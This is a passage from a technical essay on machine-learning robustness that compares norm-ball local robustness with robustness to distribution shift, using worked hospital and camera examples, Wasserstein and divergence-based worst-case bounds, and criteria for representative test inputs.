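*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) uses a simpler measure, the ratio of average performance under shift to ordinary performance. In the example above, the ordinary models keep 67%, 80% and 89% of their accuracy. The ratio is thus higher for models that are more accurate to begin with, an effect that effective robustness is designed to remove.

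A model with zero effective robustness is no worse than its peers, but they may all lose 20 points of accuracy under the shift. The measure also needs a clear trend among ordinary models, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) points out that not every shift produces one. Attacks within an l-infinity ball don't produce one, because ordinary models have almost no robustness to them however accurate they are, while models trained with several special methods do much better.

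### Local and shift robustness are independent

A small example shows that a model can have either kind of robustness without the other. Each input has two features. The true feature is +0.1 for sick patients and −0.1 for healthy ones at every hospital. The misleading feature is +5 for sick patients and −5 for healthy ones at the first hospital, and the reverse at the second. In an X-ray, the true feature could be a faint shadow in the lung, and the misleading one could be a bright marker that staff at the first hospital place on images from the ward with the sickest patients.

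One model uses only the sign of the true feature, and another uses only the sign of the misleading one:

| | Uses the true feature | Uses the misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the first hospital | 100% | 100% |
| Robustness radius at every input | 0.1 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy at the first hospital, ε = 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy at the second hospital | 100% | 0% |

The radii are the same in l-1, l-2 and l-infinity because each model depends on a single coordinate. They also do not change at the second hospital. A proof that the second model's prediction is constant within a distance of 4.9 would still be valid there, but the prediction would be wrong throughout the ball.

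No value of ε makes the norm-ball test reject only the misleading model. Both models pass when ε is below 0.1, only the misleading one passes when ε is between 0.1 and 5, and both fail when ε is above 5. More test images from the first hospital would not help either, since both features always match the diagnosis there.

If we swap the sizes of the features, the model that uses the true feature has a radius of 5 and works at both hospitals, while the other model has a radius of 0.1 and fails at the second hospital. A model with a large or small radius can therefore either work or fail at the second hospital.

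The complete reversal is artificial, but real models can rely on such markers. Freiesleben and Grote cite a pneumonia model that relied on details such as hooks at the edges of X-rays.

### ImageNet models under synthetic and natural shifts

The example doesn't show how often models in practice have one kind of robustness without the other. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings, which required about a billion predictions. The models included 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust and 30 trained on much more data than usual. In this study, a *synthetic* shift alters existing images, for example with blur, simulated fog or an l-2 or l-infinity attack. A *natural* shift uses only unmodified images, such as ImageNetV2, video frames, or ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in varied scenes.

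Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under most natural shifts very well. The line fitted to standard models explained nearly all of the variation between them on ImageNetV2 and 95% on ObjectNet. Few models were far above the line, even among those that did well under synthetic shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with robustness to norm-ball attacks.

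These correlations are for averages over many synthetic tests. Robustness on some individual tests, such as changes in brightness, correlated more strongly with robustness to new datasets. But models trained on images with altered brightness had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

Larger training sets were the main exception, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Among the more accurate models, the best on ImageNetV2 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. One model trained on 300 million images had −0.23 points, although another that used the same collection had +1.1. In a separate experiment, Taori and colleagues cut the standard training set by factors of up to 32, and accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. More images of the same kind therefore seem to improve only accuracy, and the variety of the data may matter more than the amount.

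### Training on adversarial examples

Studies disagree about whether training on adversarial examples helps or harms under shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, give a theoretical reason to expect harm, which the dual-norm rule makes easy to see. Suppose that the true and the misleading feature are equally large and always agree in training. A linear score with weights (1, 0) uses only the true feature, and one with weights (0.5, 0.5) gives the same scores on the training data. An attacker with radius ε can lower the score by ε times the dual norm of the weights:

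| Attacker's norm | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| l-1 | ε | 0.5ε |
| l-2 | ε | 0.71ε |
| l-infinity | ε | ε |

Against l-1 and l-2 attacks, a model is more robust if it also uses the misleading feature, because the attacker then has to divide its budget. Using both features doesn't help against an l-infinity attacker, which can change each by the full ε. But if the misleading feature is 50 times as large, as in the hospital example, weights of (0, 0.02) give the same scores, and an l-infinity attacker can lower them by only 0.02ε. Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in a linear regression with five features, of which only two determined the output. Training against l-1 and l-2 attacks increased reliance on the other three, but training against l-infinity attacks did so only when those three had a larger scale.

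They then tested 20 networks trained on adversarial examples, ten using the l-2 norm and ten using l-infinity. In one test, they placed objects on new backgrounds and measured how much more accuracy fell when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own. This gap was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the l-2 networks and five of the l-infinity networks. For one l-2 network, it was 18.9% of the original accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

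A second test used pictures of land birds and waterbirds. In training, 95% of the birds appeared against a matching background, such as water for a waterbird. All ten l-2 networks and six of the l-infinity networks lost more accuracy than ordinary networks did on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

On ObjectNet, where backgrounds and viewpoints are unusual, networks trained on adversarial examples kept a smaller share of their ImageNet accuracy than ordinary networks. On blurred and noisy ImageNet photographs, which keep their usual backgrounds, both kinds of network kept about the same share. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does harm only when a shift breaks a misleading correlation. The ObjectNet result supports this less strongly than the background tests do, because less accurate models may keep a smaller share of their accuracy however they are trained.

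They also showed the effect in reverse by tinting CIFAR-10 images so that half of the classes were usually slightly red and the other half slightly green. The tint gave the networks a shortcut that made them more robust in the norm-ball sense. The more reliably it matched the class, the more accurate the networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints.

Other results favour training on adversarial examples. Taori and colleagues compared accuracy on single video frames with accuracy on the worst of the neighbouring frames. Networks trained against norm-ball attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. This gain makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly, much like members of a norm ball. But the networks' average relative robustness was negative, at −8.5 and −0.7 points, because the training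 had reduced their ordinary accuracy so much. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one such network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7.

Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings that focused on individual birds and tested them on recordings from microphones left outdoors, which often pick up several species at once. Training on adversarial examples improved the average score by up to 10.5% (for example, from 40 to about 44) compared with ordinary training. The score measures how well a network ranks recordings that contain a species above those that do not.

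*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues vary how often the misleading feature matches the label in training and how easy each feature is to learn. A feature is easier to learn when the classes are further apart on it relative to its random spread. If the misleading feature matches the label only moderately often, l-infinity perturbations of the training data can reduce reliance on it. If it almost always matches, they help only when the true feature is easier to learn. The hospital example is the worst case because the misleading feature almost always matches the label and is also easier to learn than the true one. Wang and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, so it is unclear how well the results apply to photographs or sound.

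Moayeri and colleagues measure the gap between two conditions, while Heinrich and colleagues measure performance under shift directly. These measures can conflict, because a training method can widen the gap and still raise performance in both conditions. In the video results the conflict is reversed, and the same networks improve on one measure but get worse on the other.

Croce and colleagues found that models on their leaderboard with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on shifted versions of the dataset. This suggests that resistance to norm-ball attacks persists under some distribution shifts. It does not imply that these models are more accurate than others without an attack.

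### The nearest adversarial example and ordinary disturbances

A norm ball might seem a reasonable model of sensor faults and measurement errors, since these change individual inputs. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) argues that increasing the l-2 distance to the nearest adversarial example provably increases robustness to random noise. For other disturbances, this distance may not reflect the changes that occur.

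Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, show that the distance can also rank inputs wrongly. They measure probabilistic robustness by drawing disturbances from a model of real errors instead of uniformly from a ball. These errors may differ between inputs.

If a rule predicts class 1 only when both features are above 0, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 10) have the same robustness radius, because both are at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary. If each feature has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the second input keeps its class 84% of the time, but the first keeps it only 71% of the time because an error in either feature can change it.

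Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on a flower dataset and a radar dataset, drawing 10,000 random disturbances for each test input. The two rankings of the inputs agreed only partly, and the level of agreement depended on the assumed size of the disturbances.

They also trained a network to predict whether visibility at Graz airport would be below 10 kilometres. The data included ten alternative estimates of the network's ten weather variables for each hour, which indicate how uncertain the inputs are. Many predictions almost never changed when the inputs varied within this uncertainty, and none had more than a 50% chance of changing. An airport could use these probabilities directly, but could not calculate them from the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

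Scher and Trügler consider their sampling method suitable only for inputs with few features. That seems too pessimistic, since the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of features. For photographs, the bigger obstacle is finding a realistic distribution of disturbances. They also separate their question from distribution shift, which they treat as a matter of a classifier's overall accuracy. But it is also a distribution shift if the disturbances a classifier meets in use differ from the modelled ones.

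### Pre-trained models and fine-tuning

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model pre-trained on broad data, and adapt it to their own task. *Accuracy on the Line* describes pre-training as a promising way to improve accuracy under shift, citing CLIP as an example. But in 2022, *Models Out of Line* called models that beat the usual trend "exceedingly rare".

According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), a very mild shift can cause a disproportionate drop in the performance of CLIP models if their pre-training data rarely contained anything like it. Performance dropped less in models trained from scratch. More generally, the paper warns that a model's advantage at one strength of a shift may disappear when the shift becomes only slightly stronger. A result at one strength is therefore incomplete, just as robust accuracy is when measured at only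 one radius.

Pre-training also makes the definition harder to apply. P is usually the distribution of ImageNet photographs, but CLIP was trained on a much wider collection of images. A set of sketches may count as shifted relative to ImageNet even though CLIP's training data included many sketches. CLIP's small drop in accuracy on the set would then show that it had trained on similar images, which is useful but different from robustness to new kinds of images.

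*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) tracks both kinds of robustness as a pre-trained network learns new tasks. The researchers produced 231 models with seven methods, ranging from adjusting only the last layer to adjusting every parameter. On a dataset with 256 kinds of objects, several methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under l-infinity attacks of 1/255 rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10%.

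Accuracy under shift behaved differently. Li and colleagues trained on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested on others, such as photographs. Accuracy on the new styles rose with ordinary accuracy, levelled off somewhat below it and then fell only slightly. Adjusting every parameter gave the best average accuracy on new styles, 73%, against 61% for adjusting only the last layer. Yet both methods gave a poor balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attacks. A developer who chose a method by its accuracy on new styles could therefore get a model that is easy to attack.

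Models trained on photographs averaged only 64% on the other styles, while those trained on infographics averaged 73%. This gap may again reflect harder test data, because the shifted test included photographs only for the models trained on infographics. If photographs are the easiest style, the gap is weak evidence about which training data make a model robust.

### Robustness or generalisation?

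Some researchers would call good performance under distribution shift generalisation rather than robustness, because in their view the shift only makes generalising to new data harder. Heinrich and colleagues, for example, call performance on the outdoor recordings generalisation and keep "adversarial robustness" for norm-bounded changes. By contrast, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* treats "robustness to distribution shifts" and "out-of-distribution generalization" as synonyms, and Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, include generalising to unseen data in their definition of robustness. Scher and Trügler mention a draft from the US standards agency NIST in which "robustness" means performance in other settings and "reliability" refers to sensitivity to small changes in the input.

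The hospital example is a reason to give shift robustness a separate name. Local robustness compares a model's outputs at x and x′, while shift robustness compares averages over different sets of inputs. Using the same word for both is harmful if a developer proves local robustness and a buyer takes that as a promise of shift robustness.

Freiesleben and Grote defend the broad use of "robustness". They give three reasons against using "out-of-distribution generalisation" instead:

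- The term leaves open which distributions count and how large a drop is acceptable.
- It covers only performance in use, whereas predictions and explanations can be robust too.
- Robustness is a causal notion, so it can guide developers who want to improve a model.

The first reason is weak, because claims about generalisation can also specify a family of distributions and a tolerance, and many claims about robustness specify neither. The second is better, because one definition can then cover everything from a single prediction to a whole hospital. The third depends on whether a developer knows what caused the shift. Knowing that accuracy fell after a scanner was replaced suggests a remedy, but a lower score on an unfamiliar dataset often doesn't suggest one.

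"Generalisation" describes covariate shift well, because the link between images and diagnoses stays the same and the model only has to apply it to new images. Under concept shift that link changes, so a model that has learned the old diagnostic rule perfectly will fail, and it would be odd to blame this on poor generalisation.

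## Whether one definition can cover both perturbations and shift

Local robustness is a worst case over inputs near x, and shift robustness is a worst case over a family of distributions. One formula can express both if the family consists of all distributions within some distance of the test distribution P:

worst-case risk = the largest E_Q[loss(x, y)] over all Q with D(P, Q) ≤ ε

The loss measures how wrong the model is on an input x with label y, and D is a distance between distributions. If the loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, E_Q[loss] is the error rate under Q. Researchers call the worst-case value of E_Q[loss] the *distributionally robust risk*, and its meaning depends almost entirely on D.

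### The cost of moving probability

The Wasserstein distance treats P as a heap of sand that someone has to reshape into Q. A transport plan (mathematicians call it a coupling) states how much probability goes from each x to each x′. The p-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p(P, Q) = the smallest value of (E‖x′ − x‖ᵖ)^(1/p) over all plans

W₁ is the average distance that probability has to move. As p grows, long moves count for more, and W∞ is the length of the longest move under the plan that makes this length as small as possible. For example, if P puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and Q puts half at 0.2 and half at 1, the optimal plan moves half the probability by 0.2. Then W₁ is 0.1, W₂ is about 0.14 and W∞ is 0.2.

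Labels need a rule too. Most of the work below forbids a plan to change them, by making such a change infinitely expensive.

### Why the infinity-Wasserstein ball gives the usual worst case

If D is W∞, the distributionally robust risk is exactly the average worst case over norm balls:

the largest E_Q[loss(x, y)] over Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε  =  E_P[ the largest loss(x′, y) with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ]

The proof has two halves:

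1. Replace every x by the worst x′ in its ball. The altered inputs have some distribution Q, and no probability has moved further than ε, so W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε. The left side is therefore at least as large as the right.
2. Take any Q with W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε. Some plan turns P into Q without moving anything further than ε. Whatever starts at x ends up inside the ball around x, where its loss is at most the worst loss in that ball. Averaging over x shows that the left side is at most as large as the right.

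With a loss of 0 or 1, the right side is the expected robust risk R(ε) that robust accuracy estimates. If P puts all its probability on one input, the risk is 0 exactly when the model is right throughout that input's ball, so local robustness with a correct prediction is a special case. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) proves the equality and shows that for any finite p the distributional worst case is at least as bad. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) proves the equality for attackers who may choose x′ at random.

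Both halves need technical conditions. In the first, the loss may approach an upper limit in a ball without reaching it, and the set of inputs that have an adversarial example may be too irregular to have a probability. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that this set can be too irregular in the standard (Borel) framework even when the classifier's decision region is well-behaved. For two classes and real-valued vectors, they prove the equality for every Lebesgue-measurable decision region, which includes practically any region that someone could write down. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) instead assumes that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values. The second half needs a plan whose longest move is at most ε, which the 2019 paper obtains as the limit of plans whose longest moves are below ε + 1/n. Ordinary neural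 networks compute continuous scores, so these conditions are not an obstacle in practice.

A more important restriction is that each perturbed input keeps its original label. Pydi and Jog note that the equality holds for the condition Gourdeau and colleagues call "constant in the ball". The distributional version therefore has the same inclusion error as norm balls. If the norm ball around a handwritten 8 contains a 3, some distribution Q in the Wasserstein ball includes that 3 with the label "8".

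### A budget that inputs share

Under W₁, ε limits the average move, so 1% of the probability may move 100ε if the rest stays put. An attacker can then save its budget on inputs that are hard to attack and spend it on easy ones. The table compares two models that classify every unaltered input correctly, with ε = 0.1:

| Model | Change needed for an error | Worst error if every move is at most 0.1 | Worst error if the average move is at most 0.1 |
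|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 at every input | 0% | 50% |
| D | 0.05 at 10% of inputs, 2 at the others | 10% | 14.75% |

Model C is perfectly robust under W∞, but under W₁ the attacker can move half of the inputs by 0.2. Against model D, moving the fragile tenth of inputs by 0.05 uses 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of the W₁ budget, and the remaining 0.095 is enough to move another 4.75% of inputs by 2. C is therefore more robust than D under W∞ but less robust under W₁.

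In general, the worst error under W₁ is the smallest value, over all t > 0, of

ε/t + E[ max(0, 1 − d(x)/t) ]

where d(x) is the change needed for an error at x. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) uses this formula. Setting t = 0.2 for model C and t = 2 for model D gives the figures in the table.

The W₁ condition is harsh because it lets an attacker change a few images completely. Two images with values between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart in l-infinity, so an attacker whose average budget is the benchmark radius of 8/255 can replace 3.1% of the images with any others and keep the old labels. Every classifier that uses more than one class then has a worst-case error of at least 3.1%.

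Larger values of p lie between these extremes. Staib and Jegelka trained MNIST networks against W_p budgets of 0.1 with p = 2, 3, 4 and 7, and recorded how much of the budget each training image received. As p grew, the individual budgets clustered around 0.1, as expected if W_p approaches the norm-ball condition.

Norm-ball results can also give a guarantee under W₁. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) proves that

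error under Q ≤ R(ε) + W₁(P, Q)/ε  for every ε > 0

At most a share W₁(P, Q)/ε of the probability can move further than ε, and R(ε) bounds the error from the rest. Anyone with a robustness curve can pick the ε that gives the lowest total bound. For a shift of W₁ = 0.1, model D's bound is about 15% (at ε just below 2), close to the true worst case of 14.75%. This bound is probably the best practical argument for the unified view, because it turns a measurement on norm balls into a statement about accuracy under shift.

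### Certificates over families of distributions

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, bound the worst expected loss when the average *squared* l-2 move is at most B. Instead of enforcing the limit, they charge the attacker a price γ for each unit of squared distance. For every γ ≥ 0,

worst expected loss ≤ γB + E_P[ the largest value of loss(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² over all x′ ]

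and the best choice of γ makes the two sides equal. If γ = 2, B = 0.05 and the expectation is 0.3, the worst expected loss is at most 0.4. Since P is unknown, they estimate the expectation from n training examples and add an error term that shrinks like 1/√n.

The guarantee assumes a bounded loss. Computing it reliably also requires the loss to be smooth in x and γ to be large, so that the search for the worst x′ has a single peak. The smoothness requirement rules out ReLU networks, for which the search is NP-hard, and the large γ limits the certificate to fairly small shifts. In the MNIST experiment, the single-peak condition held for only 98% of the training data. Sinha and colleagues admit that the bounds may be too large for security-critical uses, and their plots of the certificate leave out the error term.

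A bound on the loss is also weaker than a bound on errors. The common cross-entropy loss is −ln of the probability the model assigns to the true class, so a wrong prediction has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An expected loss of 0.4 therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most 58%.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, bound accuracy directly and assume nothing about the network. They add random noise to each input before classifying it. Two inputs that are close together produce noisy versions with heavily overlapping distributions, so the model's chance of being right is nearly the same for both. Averaging over a transport plan gives, for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ,

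|acc_P − acc_Q| ≤ erf( ε / (2√2 σ) )  whenever W₁(P, Q) ≤ ε

where erf is the error function from statistics. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.1 costs at most 8 percentage points and a shift of 0.5 at most 38. The guarantee applies to the noisy model, whose ordinary accuracy may be lower, and it covers overall accuracy rather than any particular prediction.

The distance can compare something other than pixels. Kumar and colleagues also measure how much the red, green and blue channels must be rescaled to turn one image into another. One version of their method guarantees 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for colour shifts of any size. It keeps a single colour channel, picked at random, and normalises its brightness, which undoes the rescaling. But if no rescaling turns x into x′, the distance is infinite, so the guarantee covers only recoloured versions of the original images. Kumar and colleagues accept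 that distances fixed in advance may not suit changes such as weather or facial expressions.

### Three hard cases

Besides Wasserstein distances, D can be total variation or an f-divergence. *Total variation* is the smallest share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q, regardless of how far it moves. An *f-divergence* averages a convex function of the ratio between the probabilities that Q and P give to each input. Examples include the Kullback–Leibler (KL) and chi-squared divergences.

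The table shows how far three shifts at the pneumonia hospital are from P. The images have 224 by 224 pixels, and we assume that the old scanner could not have produced the darker ones.

| Shift | W₁ with fixed labels | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rises from 10% to 40% of patients | infinite | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| A new scanner lowers every pixel by 0.1 | 22.4 in l-2, 0.1 in l-infinity | 1 | infinite |
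| A new diagnostic rule changes 6% of labels | infinite | 0.06 | infinite |

No column gives a small, finite distance for all three.

A Wasserstein ball with fixed labels excludes any change in class balance, even a rise in the share of sick patients from 10% to 11%, because some labels would have to change from healthy to sick. Total variation and KL balls can include the rise to 40%, but balls that large also include much more harmful shifts. The previous section's model has an error rate of 6.5%, which would increase to 11% after the rise to 40%. The worst case at the same distance is 36.5% under total variation, 33% under KL and 31% under chi-squared.

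These three distances also cannot tell two models with the same accuracy apart. Under total variation, the worst Q moves probability from inputs that the model gets right to inputs that it gets wrong, so the error rate simply rises by the size of the ball. Under an f-divergence, the worst Q raises the weight of all the model's errors by the same factor. In both cases the worst error depends only on the ordinary error rate. (With a smooth loss, models can differ, because reweighting then favours the inputs with the highest loss.)

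If images from the old hospital and a new one never coincide, the total variation distance between them is 1, its maximum, and a ball of that size contains every distribution. Sinha and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both prefer Wasserstein distances for this reason, but a finite Wasserstein distance can still be too large to give a useful guarantee. The new scanner in the table moves images an l-2 distance of 22.4, at which Kumar and colleagues' bound with σ = 0.5 allows accuracy to fall by 100 percentage points. That example changes only the scanner, while a new hospital would also bring new patients.

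Vepakomma's *Robustness in train and test time* makes the same point with photographs of dogs in a forest and dogs on roads. The two sets are very far apart because many unimportant pixels differ, and bounds based on this distance can be nearly vacuous. Such distances also don't explain the linear trends in accuracy from the previous section.

The two-feature hospital example shows the problem most clearly. The second hospital is at a Wasserstein distance of 10 from the first. In a ball of that radius, both models have a worst-case error of 100%, even though one of them is right about every patient at both hospitals.

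**A changed relation between input and label.** Total variation gives an exact bound here, because the error rate of a model that was right about these patients rises by 6 points, which is also the worst case. But the rise would be the same for any such model, so it hardly measures robustness. Wasserstein distance has a similar problem if it treats a label change as a move of finite length. If that length is 1, the distribution under the new rule is within 0.06 of P in W₁, but so is every distribution in which a different 6% of patients have new labels.

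*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka) also discusses drawbacks of both f-divergences and Wasserstein distances, and studies a third kind of distance based on kernel functions. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) instead combines f-divergences and Wasserstein distances. An attacker can move an input, with a penalty of θ₁ per unit of squared distance, or change its weight, with a penalty set by θ₂. The paper looks for the smallest total penalty needed to raise the model's expected loss to a chosen level, a kind of robustness radius for a whole dataset. If θ₁ is infinite, the attacker can only reweight inputs, and if θ₂ is infinite, the attacker can only move them.

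This criterion can handle a new class balance and a new scanner together, so it is the strongest candidate for a single definition. It still excludes a new diagnostic rule, because labels remain fixed. The result also depends on how θ₁ is weighted against θ₂, and nobody knows how many extra pneumonia patients are equivalent to a slightly darker X-ray. The weighting can change whether a model that tolerates new patients but not noise looks better or worse than one that tolerates noise but not new patients.

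### Unifying without a worst-case distribution

Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, start from a rule that turns each input x into a random changed version x′. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives x′ the same class as x. A robustness score is then a weighted sum (strictly, an integral) of H(s(x)) over the inputs, with two choices for H:

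- H(s) = 1 if s = 1 and 0 otherwise. With uniform noise in a norm ball and weights from the data distribution, the score is essentially the share of inputs that are locally robust.
- H(s) = s. The score is then the average probability that the class stays the same, which suits shifts that change inputs at random.

The rule can be small noise or a large change of image style, so one framework covers both. Tibo and colleagues insist that robustness is separate from accuracy, and a classifier that always gives the same answer gets the highest possible score. They link the two by a simple inequality:

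accuracy after the change ≥ accuracy before − share of inputs whose true class changes − share whose predicted class changes

If a model is 93.5% accurate, and the rule changes the true class of 1% of inputs and the prediction on 4%, accuracy afterwards is at least 88.5%. This bound is easy to use and needs no distance between distributions, but it works badly when the class balance changes. To raise the share of patients with pneumonia from 10% to 40%, the rule has to turn 30% of all patients from healthy to sick. A perfect model changes its prediction for the same 30%, so the guaranteed accuracy is only 40%, although the true accuracy is still 100%. A new diagnostic rule doesn't fit the framework, which assigns true classes to inputs in the same way before and after the change.

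*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) also aims to separate robustness from accuracy. It requires that a robustness measure never rise as the shift gets stronger, and that it distinguish models only by their response to the shift. Accuracy fails the second requirement because it gives different scores to a perfect classifier and a constant one, although the shift affects neither.

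The proposed alternative, *posterior agreement*, compares the probabilities that a model gives to the classes before and after a shift. As a simplified illustration, suppose someone draws one class from each set of probabilities. If the probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) before and (0.8, 0.2) after, the two draws match 74% of the time. If they are (0.2, 0.8) after, the draws match 26% of the time. The full method also sharpens or flattens all the probabilities by a common factor, chosen to maximize agreement over the dataset. Sharpening raises agreement when predictions stay the same but lowers it when they change.

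Posterior agreement needs no labels, and Carvalho and colleagues apply it both to attacks and to changes such as new lighting. It would also identify the model that uses the misleading feature in the two-feature example if the same patients had scans at both hospitals, since only that model's predictions would change. But it compares a test set with a shifted version of the same set, and a real second hospital has different patients. It also assumes covariate shift, so it would not detect a new diagnostic rule.

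### One definition or several?

The argument for one definition is strongest where the mathematics is exact. The norm-ball worst case is a distributional worst case, and the bound R(ε) + W₁/ε can be used to transfer results from one setting to the other. Another argument is that real changes occur in combination. Blanchet and colleagues cite studies in which models that coped with a new mix of subpopulations were still vulnerable to corrupted inputs. Separate tests can miss a model that fails only when both changes occur together.

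An obvious objection is that the distributional formula covers both cases only because it leaves D and ε open, much as Freiesleben and Grote's verbal definition covers everything by leaving the target, modifier, domain and tolerance open. Someone who wants to apply the formula to a new hospital has to find a distance that puts the new hospital's distribution close and irrelevant distributions far away. This is the same problem as choosing a perturbation set, but for whole datasets.

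Separate definitions are useful because they match what people can check. A verifier can prove local robustness at one input without knowing P, and a system can repeat the check for each new patient. A distributional guarantee is an average, so it may hold even if the model fails for one patient. Global robustness in the strict sense doesn't fit the formula either, because it covers inputs that P never produces.

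A new scanner changes individual images and the whole distribution at once, so one event can matter to both definitions. This overlap does not make the separation between them artificial. A hospital could test the scanner's effect on individual images by scanning the same patients on both machines, but it would still need labelled data from its own patients to learn the model's accuracy there. The distributional formula is useful as a common notation for both tests, but so far no choice of D lets one result replace the other.

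## When a set of test inputs is representative

At ε = 0.005, Izza and Marques-Silva's one-feature classifier is locally robust everywhere except close to its switching point, between about 0.6896 and 0.6996. The share of test inputs at which it is robust depends on where the tester looks:

| Test inputs | Locally robust |
|---|---|
| the five training points | 100% |
| random numbers between 0 and 1 | 99% |
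| random numbers between 0.69 and 0.70 | 4% |
| the switching point alone | 0% |

All four figures are correct, and the model, norm and radius are the same for each. To generalize any of them to the inputs the model receives in use, the tester needs a representativeness criterion, a stated condition on the test inputs that justifies the generalization. The definition of local robustness doesn't supply one. *Robustness of Neural Networks* points out that the definition doesn't specify which inputs to check, so testers typically choose them ad hoc.

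### Matching a population or covering it

Kyla Chasalow and Karen Levy argue in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) that "representative" has no single precise meaning. The word can describe a sample that is typical, that matches the population's proportions, or that includes every kind of member. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), Line Clemmensen and Rune Kjærsgaard distinguish between mimicking the target population's distribution and covering the input space, a contrast they consider especially important for AI. A sample that does one well may do the other badly.

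For example, suppose 1% of the photographs a car's camera takes are taken at night, and a model is robust on 99% of daytime photographs and 70% of night ones. A sample of 1,000 photographs with the same proportions as in use contains about 10 night photographs and gives a figure of about 98.7%. That figure is right for overall use, but 10 photographs are far too few to reveal the problem at night. A sample with 500 of each gives 84.5% and reveals the problem clearly. A tester who knows that 1% of photographs are taken at night can still recover the overall figure from this sample by giving the daytime result a weight of 99% and the night result a weight of 1%.

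Four criteria make one or the other idea precise:

| Criterion | What a good result guarantees | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws from the distribution of use | an interval for the share of robust inputs in use | use changes, or the draws are related |
| Coverage of every region above a given probability | a region without failures in the test has few failures in use | the failures form a region of a shape that the criterion leaves out |
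| Coverage of stated operating conditions | a separate result for each condition | a condition that nobody listed |
| Coverage of subgroups and rare cases | a separate result for each group | a fragile group hidden inside the listed ones |

### Independent draws

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs independently from the distribution of use, and a verifier proves the model robust at 950 of them and finds adversarial examples at the other 50. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the share of robust inputs in use is

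0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) = 0.95 ± 0.0135

or 93.6% to 96.4%. If many testers did this, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. The size of the images, the size of the network and the total number of inputs in use do not enter the formula. To halve the width of the interval, the tester needs four times as many inputs.

It matters a great deal whether the inputs were drawn independently. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are scans of 20 patients, 50 per patient, and the model is either robust on all of a patient's scans or on none. If it is robust on 950 scans, it is robust for 19 of the 20 patients. The 95% interval for 19 out of 20 runs from about 75% to 99.9%, so the scans provide much less information than 1,000 independent inputs would. Video frames from a single drive cause the same problem.

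A tester also learns little about rare conditions from independent draws. If a condition occurs in one input out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 inputs doesn't contain it. The interval for the overall share is still valid, but the model may fail every time the condition occurs.

Most benchmark results do not meet this criterion, because their test images were not drawn from the inputs of any particular application. The leading robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.71% of 10,000 images, has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.9 percentage points. But that interval applies only to images collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, and few products will process such images.

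### Operating conditions and subgroups

Software engineers have long used operational profiles, which list the ways people will use a system and how often each will occur. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (2021). They divide the input space into small cells, estimate how often the model goes wrong in each, and weight the cells by how often inputs fall into them.

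A simplified version for a car's camera could look like this:

| Condition | Inputs where the model fails | Share of use in a southern city | Share of use in a northern town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Night | 5% | 9% | 35% |
| Snow | 30% | 1% | 15% |
| Weighted total | | 1.65% | 6.75% |

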